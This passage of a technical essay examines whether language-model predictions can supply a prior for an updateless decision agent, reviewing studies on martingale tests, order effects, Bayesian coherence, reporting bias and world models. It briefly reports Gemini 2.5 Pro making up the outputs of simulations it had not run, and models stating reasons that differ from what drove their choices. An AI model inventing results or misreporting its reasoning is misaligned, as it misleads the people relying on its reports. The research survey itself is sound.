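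Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether in-context learning counts as Bayesian depends on the assumptions. That conclusion is reasonable for explaining how models learn, but an updateless agent would still have to choose among priors, and the conclusion doesn't show that a large language model's predictions would fit any of them.

### The martingale test

It is possible to check whether predictions are consistent with some prior without knowing which one. Consider a predictor who starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and has seen one head. Under this prior, the chance of heads on the next toss is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), which is 2/3. If the order of tosses makes no difference, the toss after that must also have a 2/3 chance of heads, given the same evidence. The predictor can work out this second figure by considering both ways the next toss might go. Heads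 would raise the chance to 3/4, and tails would lower it to 2/4. Weighting each case by its probability gives

2/3 = 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4

More generally, for any exchangeable sequence,

P(next is heads | data) = Σ P(next is x | data) · P(following is heads | data, x)

where x is either heads or tails. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A Bayesian can expect to change its mind, but it cannot expect to change it in a particular direction, because imagined tosses contain no new information. Suppose instead that a model gives 2/3 after one head, but then only 0.5 after two heads and 0.6 after a head and a tail. The average is about 0.53, so the model expects its own estimate to fall before anything has happened.

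Failing this test rules out any prior over a fixed bias, although passing it does not prove that a predictor is Bayesian. A model that fails could still be Bayesian about the text it predicts. People who make up coin tosses tend to alternate too much, so a model that has read many made-up sequences might be right to expect the next written result to differ from the last. Whether its hypotheses should be about the text or the coin is a separate question.

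*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applies the test to Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its motivating example is a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have reported results and a company uses a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients is irrelevant by design. If the model's forecast depends on which missing patient it fills in first, the company has no single forecast to act on.

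Falck and colleagues first used coins with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. They gave each model 50 tosses, had it repeatedly generate either 25 or 100 more, and compared the results with the range that a Bayesian predictor would produce. Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Failures were more common over 100 tosses. In the second experiment, they gave the models 100 numbers from a bell curve to continue, and every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The third experiment described patients in words. Half of the patients had a symptom, and a disease affected 70 percent of those with the symptom and 30 percent of those without it. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

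They also measured how quickly the models' predictions became more certain as the number of tosses grew. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 gained certainty more slowly than a Bayesian would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to Bayesian behavior. Falck and colleagues concluded that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

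The longer runs are weaker evidence than the short ones because, as Falck and colleagues note, a model that usually behaves like a Bayesian may occasionally do something else, such as imitate a different kind of document. If the chance of such a slip is 1 percent at each toss, the chance of at least one is 22 percent over 25 tosses and 63 percent over 100. The models are also several generations old. But the failures on short runs of numbers and on patient descriptions are harder to attribute to accumulated slips, and an agent would need to weigh evidence in words far more often than predict coin tosses.

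The test is also limited because passing it would have shown only that a model's predictions fit some reasonable prior, not which one. Falck and colleagues found that, with 50 tosses already in the prompt, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favoured tails hardly changed their reference range.

### What does order sensitivity cost?

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models fail the exact test but argue that it is the wrong standard for a predictor. They instead measure how many extra bits a model loses compared with an ideal Bayesian, using log loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to what happened. They prove that the average loss from using one arbitrary order of the examples is the sum of the loss that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over all the orders and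 an extra loss from relying on a single order, which is zero only if the order makes no difference.

The losses were small in their tests of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. After 256 coin tosses, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.020 bits per prediction compared with the Bayesian ideal, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 0.011. With four possible symbols instead of two, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures are for predictions adjusted slightly so that no option has a probability near zero.

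Chlon and colleagues trace much of the order effect to positional encoding, the information a transformer receives about each token's position in the text. They restarted the 7-billion-parameter model's position numbers at the beginning of each example, so the numbers no longer indicated which example came first. The variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, while the model's loss rose slightly. They also trained small transformers from scratch and found almost no variation in the one without positional encoding. This second result is limited evidence, because they had designed that network to ignore order without positional encoding.

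Removing position information does not help in every task. In a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the model's loss from 0.12 to 0.66. An agent reading a history of events needs to know their order, even if it should ignore the order of independent reports.

Low loss is also weak evidence of a prior. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), which reviews this literature, cautions that good average loss alone cannot establish Bayesian behaviour. After 256 tosses, for example, predicting the observed frequency of heads is almost as good as Bayesian inference, whatever the prior. Chlon and colleagues therefore made the same comparison with much less data. After a single example with four possible symbols, the smaller Qwen model's predictions, averaged over orders, were 3.3 bits closer to the Bayesian ideal than to the observed frequency, which assigns zero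 probability to symbols that have not yet appeared. After 256 examples, they were only about 0.001 bits closer. The results from small samples are better evidence for something like a prior, and an updateless agent also depends on it most when it has few examples.

Later work has found order effects in tasks closer to what an agent might do. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the same piece of scientific evidence appeared either first or later in a series. Its position affected how far it moved the model's stated belief, both before and after post-training. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating a curve from a few measured points. Given the same points in different orders, the Gaussian process always reached the same final estimate, but the language model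 could reach different ones.

### Do prior and evidence add up to the posterior?

Another way to look for a prior is to measure each term in Bayes' rule for a model and check whether the terms are consistent. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with base models from five families. In one example, they measured the probability that a model gave to Jane Austen and to William Shakespeare as a speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker said "I prefer reading social observers." They also measured the probability that the model gave to that sentence when the speaker was a fan of each author. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of Austen over Shakespeare should be multiplied by the ratio of the sentence's probability from an Austen fan to its probability from a Shakespeare fan.

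Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and actual movements, both on a logarithmic scale. A value of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly. Imran and colleagues also measured the slope, which would be 1 if the model moved as far as its own probabilities require. The results cover 6,460 cases per model.

| Model family | Parameters, smaller and larger model (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope |
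|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 |

Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters. But all the models updated too little. The best slope in the table was 0.482, which means that evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplied them by only about three. The models updated in the right direction only 64 to 76 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

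The low slopes make it hard to say what a model's prior is. Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.2, then sees evidence that, by its own likelihoods, favours the hypothesis ten to one. Bayes' rule would raise the probability to 0.71, but a model with a slope of 0.48 would raise it only to about 0.43. Working backwards from 0.43 with the same likelihoods gives a prior of 0.07. An updateless agent could therefore use 0.2 or 0.07, depending on which of the model's answers its designers trusted.

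Part of the shortfall may come from the method. The slope was lower when the evidence was a sentence to which the model assigned a low probability, so the results may reflect the sentence's wording as well as how the model assessed its meaning. Imran and colleagues also point out that the probability of a phrase may not match the belief that would guide a model's actions. They tested models only up to about 15 billion parameters, so they can't establish whether the trend continues in the much larger models now in use.

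### Repeated answers and separate conversations

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model the same question repeatedly, keeping its earlier answers in the prompt. Those answers contain no new facts, so the model's probabilities should not shift on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, they shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

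The accuracy figures are evidence against treating the settled probabilities as the model's real beliefs and the early drift as a warm-up. On a set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78 percent of the time when asked directly, but the probabilities it settled on after repeated answers picked the right option only 50 percent of the time. Putting five independently generated answers in the prompt beforehand reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78 percent. Kim and colleagues also trained models to make their early predictions match their later ones, which reduced the drift further. Neither method consistently made the probabilities better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the answers were right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model's predictions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

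*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) studied the probabilities that models state in words or numbers. It looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them at their own stated odds. If someone gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each that pays $1 if it wins. The two bets cost $1.10 in total and exactly one wins, so the buyer loses $0.10.

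Filbry and colleagues asked three models about groups of related future events, such as whether a film would score above various thresholds on a review site. When they asked each question in a new conversation, the answers to more than half the groups allowed a Dutch book in almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model from the same company. With its earlier answers in context, a model can make the next one consistent with them. That may produce a coherent set of probabilities that did not exist before the conversation, and a different conversation might produce a different set.

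They then tested how well models update. In one task, a model had to identify a fictional protein from a series of experiments. The prompt gave the prior and the rules linking proteins to results. Without written reasoning, the models departed from Bayes' rule after only a few experiments, and their final success rates were at least 30 percentage points below those of a Bayesian agent. With reasoning turned on, recent models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output of simulations it had not run. Once it could run code, it wrote a real simulation and matched the Bayesian agent.

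This makes the older failures much weaker evidence about what language-model agents can calculate. It provides less support for using the pretraining distribution as a prior, because the researchers supplied the prior in the protein task. A model that reasons well can apply Bayes' rule to any numbers it receives, including numbers unrelated to its own predictions. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for scientific research keep an explicit record of their beliefs across conversations. An updateless agent could record its prior in the same way, but the written record would then be the prior, and someone would still have to decide which of the model's answers to write down.

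### When the order of evidence changes a commitment

Suppose Alice's designers fix her prior before she starts by putting a set of independent reports about drivers in a prompt. With the reports in one order, the model gives a 0.30 probability that her opponent is stubborn. With the same reports in another order, it gives 0.36. Swerving is worth 1 and daring is worth 4 − 9q, where q is the probability that the opponent is stubborn, so daring is better only when q is below 1/3. Alice therefore commits to daring under the first order, where daring is worth 1.30, and to swerving under the second, where daring is worth 0.76.

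Later evidence won't correct the difference, because an updateless agent keeps using the figure it started with. The agent also needs that figure to stay the same whenever it consults its policy. If it queried the model again with the reports in a new order, it might dare at one meeting and swerve at the next, and lose the benefit of committing to either.

The difference would barely affect log loss. If the right probability is 0.33, predicting 0.30 or 0.36 adds about 0.003 bits to the expected loss, well below the losses that Chlon and colleagues measured in Qwen. A model can therefore predict very well by their standard and still give an updateless agent contradictory advice. How often this would happen depends on how close the agent's estimate is to a threshold. In a test on 1,200 exam questions, Chlon and colleagues found that reordering the examples typically moved the probability of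 the correct answer by only 1.6 percentage points. A shift of that size would matter to Alice if her estimate were 0.32 or 0.34, but not if it were 0.1.

The designers could follow Chlon and colleagues' suggestion and average over many orders before fixing the prior. Here the average is 0.33, which makes daring worth 1.03 and swerving worth 1. Alice now has a single answer, but her estimate is only a third of a percentage point from the threshold, and rewording the reports could easily move it by more than that.

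## Can probabilities of text stand in for probabilities of world states?

Alice's designers used a language model to estimate how likely it was that her opponent was stubborn. They could have measured the probability the model assigns to a particular sentence, asked it for a number, or observed its choices. Researchers have treated each of these as evidence of what a model believes. An updateless agent needs the probability of a world state, in this case that the opponent is stubborn, and the three methods can give different answers.

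### Three readings of "belief"

A language model directly provides probabilities of text. "The other driver refused to swerve" and "the other driver held his course" report the same fact but have different probabilities. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), a philosophy paper, concludes that it is at best unclear how to infer a model's degrees of belief from these probabilities, because they apply to tokens and not to propositions, the claims that sentences express.

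*Are language models rational?* (2024) discusses a way around this. The researcher asks "Is it the case that the driver is stubborn?" and compares only two possible next tokens:

belief = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Suppose the model gives 0.06 to "yes", 0.14 to "no" and 0.80 to everything else, including evasions such as "As an AI language model". The formula gives 0.3, but it leaves out 80 percent of the probability, and someone has to decide whether an answer like "probably" counts as a yes. The result also still describes text, because it measures how an answer to that question would probably begin.

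Suppose the same model gives a stated probability of 20 percent when asked for a number. The designers then let it play Alice's game of Chicken, and it swerves. Daring is better in that game only when the probability of a stubborn opponent is below 1/3, so swerving implies a probability above 1/3. If the prize for daring rises from 4 to 10, the threshold moves to 0.6. If the model now dares, its implied probability is between 1/3 and 0.6. Daring would be the better choice at the original payoffs under both the text figure of 0.3 and the stated figure of 0.2, but the model swerved.

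An implied probability also depends on what the designers assume about the model's utilities. If the model treats a crash as −10 instead of −5, swerving at the original prize fits any probability above 3/14, or about 0.21, so the text figure of 0.3 no longer conflicts with the choice. To infer a prior from the model's choices, the designers would need to know whether it swerved because it expected a stubborn driver or because it assigned a lower utility to crashes.

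### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Some studies have found large gaps between what a model states and the probabilities implied by its outputs. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that could answer a multiple-choice question correctly but did not use the relevant information when assigning next-token probabilities. In a study of consumer choices, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that a model's stated choice probabilities differed from those implied by its actual choices.

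The gap is much smaller in stronger models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, they asked the model for three probability judgments and 13 decisions, and tested whether a single number representing its degree of belief could predict held-back answers. For highly capable models, this number ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability captured over 90 percent of this predictive power.

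They also presented the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet at two to one. These should all lead to the same choice, but weaker models often required a higher probability before betting. The differences largely disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra. So stated and implied probabilities can agree closely for single yes-or-no decisions.

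But this agreement doesn't show which probability belongs to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several independent lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each. About half the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. If Alice's designers let the model think before stating her prior, they could get a different figure by letting it think again.

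*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's decisions can also contain information that its stated probabilities omit. Suppose a model states a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. In separate conversations, it diagnoses 40 patients as ill, and 20 of those 40 are, compared with 10 of the other 60. The stated probability is right on average, but the diagnoses show that the model could distinguish between patients even though it gave them all the same probability. Yamin and colleagues found such information in every combination of model and medical task they tested. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of about 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5 or 6 percent for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5.

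Asking a model for its reasons may not help much. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked language models to choose between options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep to the treatment, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They also fitted a simple statistical model to earlier choices to estimate each attribute's weight. The statistical model correctly predicted 80.4 percent of new choices, but the attribute it identified as decisive matched the one the language model named only 61.0 percent of the time.

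Some of these mismatches were close calls. The stated and inferred reasons differed in 42 percent of cases when two attributes had nearly equal weight, against 11 percent when one clearly dominated. To test which reason drove the choice, Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2 percent of cases, compared with 36.0 percent for the stated one. The models were fairly small, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, so the gap may be narrower in the strongest systems. Still, a model playing Alice might say that it swerved because the other driver was probably stubborn, when the payoff for a crash had more effect on its choice.

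### Reporting bias

Even if all three figures agreed, they could share an error, because the model learned from what people chose to write down. People tend to leave out what everyone knows and write about what is unusual, which researchers call reporting bias. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), text underrepresents likely events and overrepresents unlikely ones. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats an example from Gordon and Van Durme's 2013 work, in which motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but news reports mention plane crashes far more.

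Suppose 1 percent of disputes end in a fight, and a fight leads to 20 times as many written accounts as a settlement. Out of 1,000 disputes, the 990 settlements produce one account each and the 10 fights produce 200 in total. Fights then make up 200 of 1,190 accounts, or 17 percent. In general, if p is the true share of fights and r is the number of accounts per fight for each account per settlement, the share of fights in the text is

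t = r · p / (r · p + 1 − p)

More text of the same kind would only make the 17 percent estimate more precise. Recovering the true rate requires knowing r, because the figure would also be 17 percent if 3.9 percent of disputes ended in fights and r were 5, or if 0.2 percent did and r were 100.

Repetition makes the problem worse, because r counts accounts, not events. If one of the ten fights becomes famous and prompts another 1,000 accounts, the share of fights rises to 1,200 out of 2,190, or 55 percent, although nothing about disputes has changed. Fiction adds accounts of events that never happened. If half of all accounts came from novels in which 60 percent of disputes ended in fights, and the share in the other half were the original 17 percent, the overall share would be 38 percent. Errors of this size could easily reverse a commitment like Alice's.

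Some facts hardly appear in text. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text is less likely to mention an object's colour if the object has one typical colour than if it comes in several. Confidential settlements are a more extreme case. If everyone who settled kept quiet about it, every real dispute in the text would end in a fight, however often people actually settled.

### Could a model recover the world behind the text?

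A defender of the proposal can reply that 17 percent is the correct answer to a question about text, and that a good predictor has to learn more than this one figure. What people write depends on what happened, who is writing and why. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote a well-known version of this view from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". In symbols,

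p(text) = Σ_w P(w) · p(text | w)

where w runs over world states and p(text | w) describes what people write when the world is in that state. A predictor that learned the two parts separately would contain P(w), which is the prior that an updateless agent needs.

Different kinds of document could help a predictor separate how often events happen from how often they are reported. Fights might appear in 17 percent of the disputes in newspapers, but in only 1 percent of those in an insurer's register that lists every dispute. One simple way to predict both figures is to learn a single rate of fights and a separate reporting pattern for each source. Designers could then get the 1 percent figure by writing a prompt in the style of the register. Novels would also distort the estimates less, because a good predictor has to recognise fiction to continue it.

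Some evidence suggests that larger models correct for what people leave out. Earlier studies found that small models amplified reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome certain types of the bias. Typical colours are an easy case, though, because children's books and dictionaries state many of them. Few texts state how often disputes end in fights, and even fewer state how often drivers are stubborn.

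*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an online essay, describes a language model as having a "world prior" and asks whether the distribution behind text differs fundamentally from it. The essay suggests that the difference may not matter much, because well-designed prompts could make up for it. But its aim is to get useful AI-safety research out of a model, which requires the model to contain the right knowledge. An updateless agent also needs the probabilities to be right, sometimes to within a few percentage points.

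The reply is also incomplete, because a model could predict both sources by learning that fights make up 17 percent of disputes in newspapers and 1 percent in registers, without representing any underlying rate. It would make the same predictions for these sources as a model that had learned about the disputes themselves. Researchers can tell the two models apart only by looking inside them or testing them on something new.

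### Evidence on internal world models

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models whose hidden states they knew, then examined the transformers' internals. In one of their examples, a process repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who joins partway through and sees "01" can be sure that the random digit comes next, while one who sees "10" can't tell whether the next step is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both should give the next digit even odds of being 0. For the digit after that, the first observer should be certain of a 0, while the second should give 0 only a one-in-four chance. To predict later tokens well, a model therefore has to track probabilities over the hidden states, even when they make no difference to its prediction of the next token.

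For a process with three hidden states, Shai and colleagues found that a linear formula could convert a trained transformer's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into the probabilities that an ideal observer would give each state. In another process, many different sets of beliefs led to the same next-token prediction. For that process, differences between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between the network's internal representations, while differences in next-token predictions accounted for 31 percent.

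This is good evidence that training on prediction alone can produce probabilities over hidden states. But the processes had only three to five states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that natural language would have too many states for a network to represent without compression, and no one knows what the compression would discard. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for similar structures in large pretrained models and found one candidate with supporting evidence from both prediction and intervention.

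The hidden states also might not be the ones a designer cares about. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes what such networks track as the smallest summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the future, which for a text predictor means future text. If newspapers were the only source on disputes, a world with 1 percent fights and an r of 20 would produce the same text as one with 3.9 percent and an r of 5, and a perfect predictor would not need to distinguish between them.

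An Othello board is a more familiar kind of state. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers read the full board from the activations of a network trained only on lists of moves, with more than 99 percent accuracy. It also cites evidence that Llama 2 represents geographical locations and dates, and concludes that language models contain world models much richer than next-token prediction requires.

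In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test of whether a model relies on the true state when it learns a new task from a little data. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The formula was not Newton's law of gravitation, and it differed for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

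They also trained models on Othello and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The models had apparently kept enough information about the board to predict the legal moves and lost some of the rest. The two Othello results are compatible, because information can be present in a network's activations without shaping what the network learns next. The second result matters more for the proposal, because an updateless agent would apply its prior to decisions unlike anything in the training text.

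*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often represent a structure described only through examples in their prompt but can't use it for prediction. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) found that demonstrations of the task can get models to use such representations. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that models keep track of people and things in ordinary stories better than human readers do. This is impressive evidence that models represent the situation a text describes, but we can learn little from it about how often such situations occur outside stories.

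A model can also represent its situation correctly and still not act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through a small maze. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. Letting it reason first made its moves more consistent with the location researchers could read from its activations, although that reading became less precise. A prior recovered from inside a model might therefore differ from the one that governs its behaviour.

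### The mapping from text to states and utilities

Using a language model as a prior takes a lot of human setup, as an early attempt shows. In *LMPriors*, Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to help decide which of two variables, such as inflation and wages, causes the other. They described the variables in a prompt, added worked examples, and compared the model's probabilities for two answers, one for each causal direction. If one answer was four times as likely as the other, they set the prior odds at four to one and combined these with evidence from data. This worked because they had reduced all possible continuations to two and decided what each would stand for.

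Some of the utilities came from GPT-3 in a similar way. In a task that involved avoiding hazards, the agent's reward included the probability that GPT-3 would call an action "good" minus the probability that GPT-3 would call it "bad". A model can therefore supply utilities as well as probabilities, but someone must first decide that these words measure what the agent should care about.

For Alice, the designers would first have to define the states. For example, a stubborn driver might be one who never swerves, or one who swerves only for lorries. Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a set of states plus a rule that assigns each input to one of them, and note that the analyst has to specify this model. The designers would also have to choose the prompt, since a newspaper and a register could give 17 percent and 1 percent for the same event. The prompt's language matters too. *OptimismBench*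 (2026) put the same questions to Google's Gemini Flash in six languages and measured an optimistic bias of 5.1 points in English and 7.5 in Chinese. Finally, the designers would need to correct for any remaining reporting bias and assign a utility to each outcome.

The developers would probably choose how to map probabilities of text to probabilities of world states. They could ask the model to choose instead, but its answer would depend on how they worded the request. A better option is to compare several mappings against good records, such as rates of kidney disease, and keep the one that comes closest. This would help with common events, but much less with predictors, lizards and other possibilities that nobody has recorded, even though these can dominate an updateless calculation.

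Whoever chooses the mapping has to fix it before the agent observes anything. If Alice could see the other driver dare and then switch to a mapping that made stubborn drivers more likely, she would have an excuse to swerve, and an opponent who predicted this would dare.

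## Can a text predictor compare policies before any observation?

Even if Alice's designers settle on a mapping from text to world states and utilities, they still need to judge each policy's expected utility before Alice sees what the other driver does. A language model might be able to supply this expected utility, because it can continue a description of a policy like any other text.

### Scoring a policy with a predictor

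The designers could write a prompt saying that Alice is about to meet another driver and that her policy is to dare whatever he does. They would have the model write many continuations, assign a utility to the outcome of each, and take the average. They would then do the same for the policy of swerving when the other driver dares, and commit Alice to the policy with the higher average. In symbols,

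value of π ≈ (1/N) · Σ U(xᵢ)

where the N continuations xᵢ come from p(text | description of π). The prompt must not reveal the other driver's move, since the estimate has to be ex ante.

The averaging can take a lot of samples. If the model gives a 0.2 chance of a stubborn opponent, 100 continuations would put the value of daring at about 2.2 with a standard error of 0.36, clearly above the 1 Alice gets for swerving. If the chance is 0.33, daring is worth only 0.03 more than swerving, and the designers would need about 80,000 continuations to bring the standard error down to half that gap. Sampling also misses rare worlds. If Lizard World has a probability of one in a million and the lizards pay $1 billion, refusing in counterfactual mugging is the better policy ex ante, but there is only a 1 percent chance that Lizard World would appear in 10,000 continuations. Many people would be happy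 with an agent that ignored the lizards, but this agent would ignore them only because its designers took too few samples.

The designers also can't score every policy. An agent that chooses between two acts after each of 100 possible observations has more than 10³⁰ policies, so someone has to choose which ones to score.

A less obvious problem is that the agent in the continuations might not follow the policy in the prompt. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a related failure with a card game. A player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. A model trained on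 these players and asked to predict a winner's first card therefore gives a heart a probability of 2/3, even though an agent that reliably played diamonds would always win. The paper calls this predictor-policy incoherence, because the model picks its first card as if a less competent player will pick the rest. A larger model or more of the same data wouldn't help, since the model already predicts the players in its training data correctly.

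Scoring whole policies should avoid this mistake, because the prompt can specify all three diamonds. But if the player in the continuations followed the plan only 70 percent of the time in each of the last two rounds, the plan would win 49 percent of the time and the procedure would recommend a heart. People often abandon announced plans, so a model might well predict that a driver who vows to dare will back down. The designers could prevent this by writing each of Alice's moves themselves when a continuation reaches it. The model would then treat those moves as evidence about the rest of the story.

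### Observing an action and choosing one

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain what is wrong with such evidence. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records never mention what the expert knew. If the model then picks box a itself, there are two ways to calculate its chance of a prize:

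P(prize | a) = P(prize is in a | expert chose a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = P(prize is in a) = 1/2

The notation do(a) means that something outside the recorded process set the action to a. The first line is correct for someone watching the expert, and the second is correct for the model, which has no information about where the prize is. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it will assign probability 1 to finding a prize whichever box it opens. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

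They also simulated a game with five slot machines, in which an expert chose the best machine 60 percent of the time. In two of three sample runs, an imitator that treated its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine. Imitators that learned only from the results of their choices moved towards the best machine in all three runs.

The same error could easily give Alice the wrong policy. Suppose 40 percent of drivers are stubborn, and drivers usually know something about their opponents. In the model's training accounts, half of the drivers facing a normal opponent commit to daring, but only a tenth of those facing a stubborn one do. Conditioning on the statement that Alice has committed to daring then lowers the probability of a stubborn opponent from 0.4 to 0.04 / 0.34, or about 0.12. The procedure therefore gives daring a value of 2.94 and selects it. But Alice knows nothing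 about her opponent, so daring is worth 0.4, and she should swerve.

Language models do make inferences of this kind. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to play a shopper considering 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the usual level. When the prompt stated a higher price, the model also filled in higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for competing products. These guesses are reasonable for a real shop, but they mean that the experiment no longer changes one price while keeping everything else the same. Simulated demand rose with price before falling, whereas demand among about 1,000 human respondents fell as the price rose.

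Telling the model that the price had been chosen at random reduced the error in predicting purchases by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent across several OpenAI models. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large. Alice's designers could similarly write that they had chosen her policy at random. Listing everything else that should stay fixed is riskier, because Gui and Toubia found that extra details can distort the answer. When they specified the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers acted as if only the price comparison mattered, buying Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival.

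### Which evidence should the agent keep?

Removing every link between a policy and facts outside the agent's control would go too far. In counterfactual mugging, if the designers assume that the predictor pays on tails with a fixed probability r whatever the agent's policy, a policy of paying is worth −$50 + $500 × r and refusing is worth $500 × r. Refusing is then always worth $50 more, and the agent loses the advantage that updateless choice was meant to provide. The designers need a calculation in which Alice's policy gives no evidence about what she secretly knows but does affect what a predictor expects of her.

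The designers could draw this line using causal order. Ortega and colleagues note that if the choice of box had come first and determined where the prize went, setting the choice and observing it would lead to the same prediction. The designers could likewise treat themselves as setting Alice's policy before the predictor examines her. Setting the policy would then change the prediction without giving evidence about her opponent's character. But this requires a causal model of the situation, and Ortega and colleagues argue that records of past behaviour don't supply one, however many there are. The designers would have to write the order of events into the prompt and hope that the model's predictions followed it.

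Without such a correction, the procedure resembles evidential decision theory. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, an online essay, makes this argument about models trained on sequences of states, actions and rewards. To choose an action, the software has the model predict the total reward for each one and picks the action with the highest prediction. Evidential decision theory recommends the same choice, because that action would be the best news about the reward. A quicker version puts a high reward in the prompt and has the model generate an action that fits it. According to the essay, such agents should cooperate with copies of themselves but struggle with cause and effect.

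One reader, in a reply, accepts the basic comparison with EDT but doubts that it settles much, because everything depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and its model wrongly predicts that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. The agent takes the $5, as predicted it gets $5, and it never tests its prediction about the $10. Making the agent try actions at random during training would expose the error, but the reader says that in problems with predictors this tends to produce behaviour closer to CDT.

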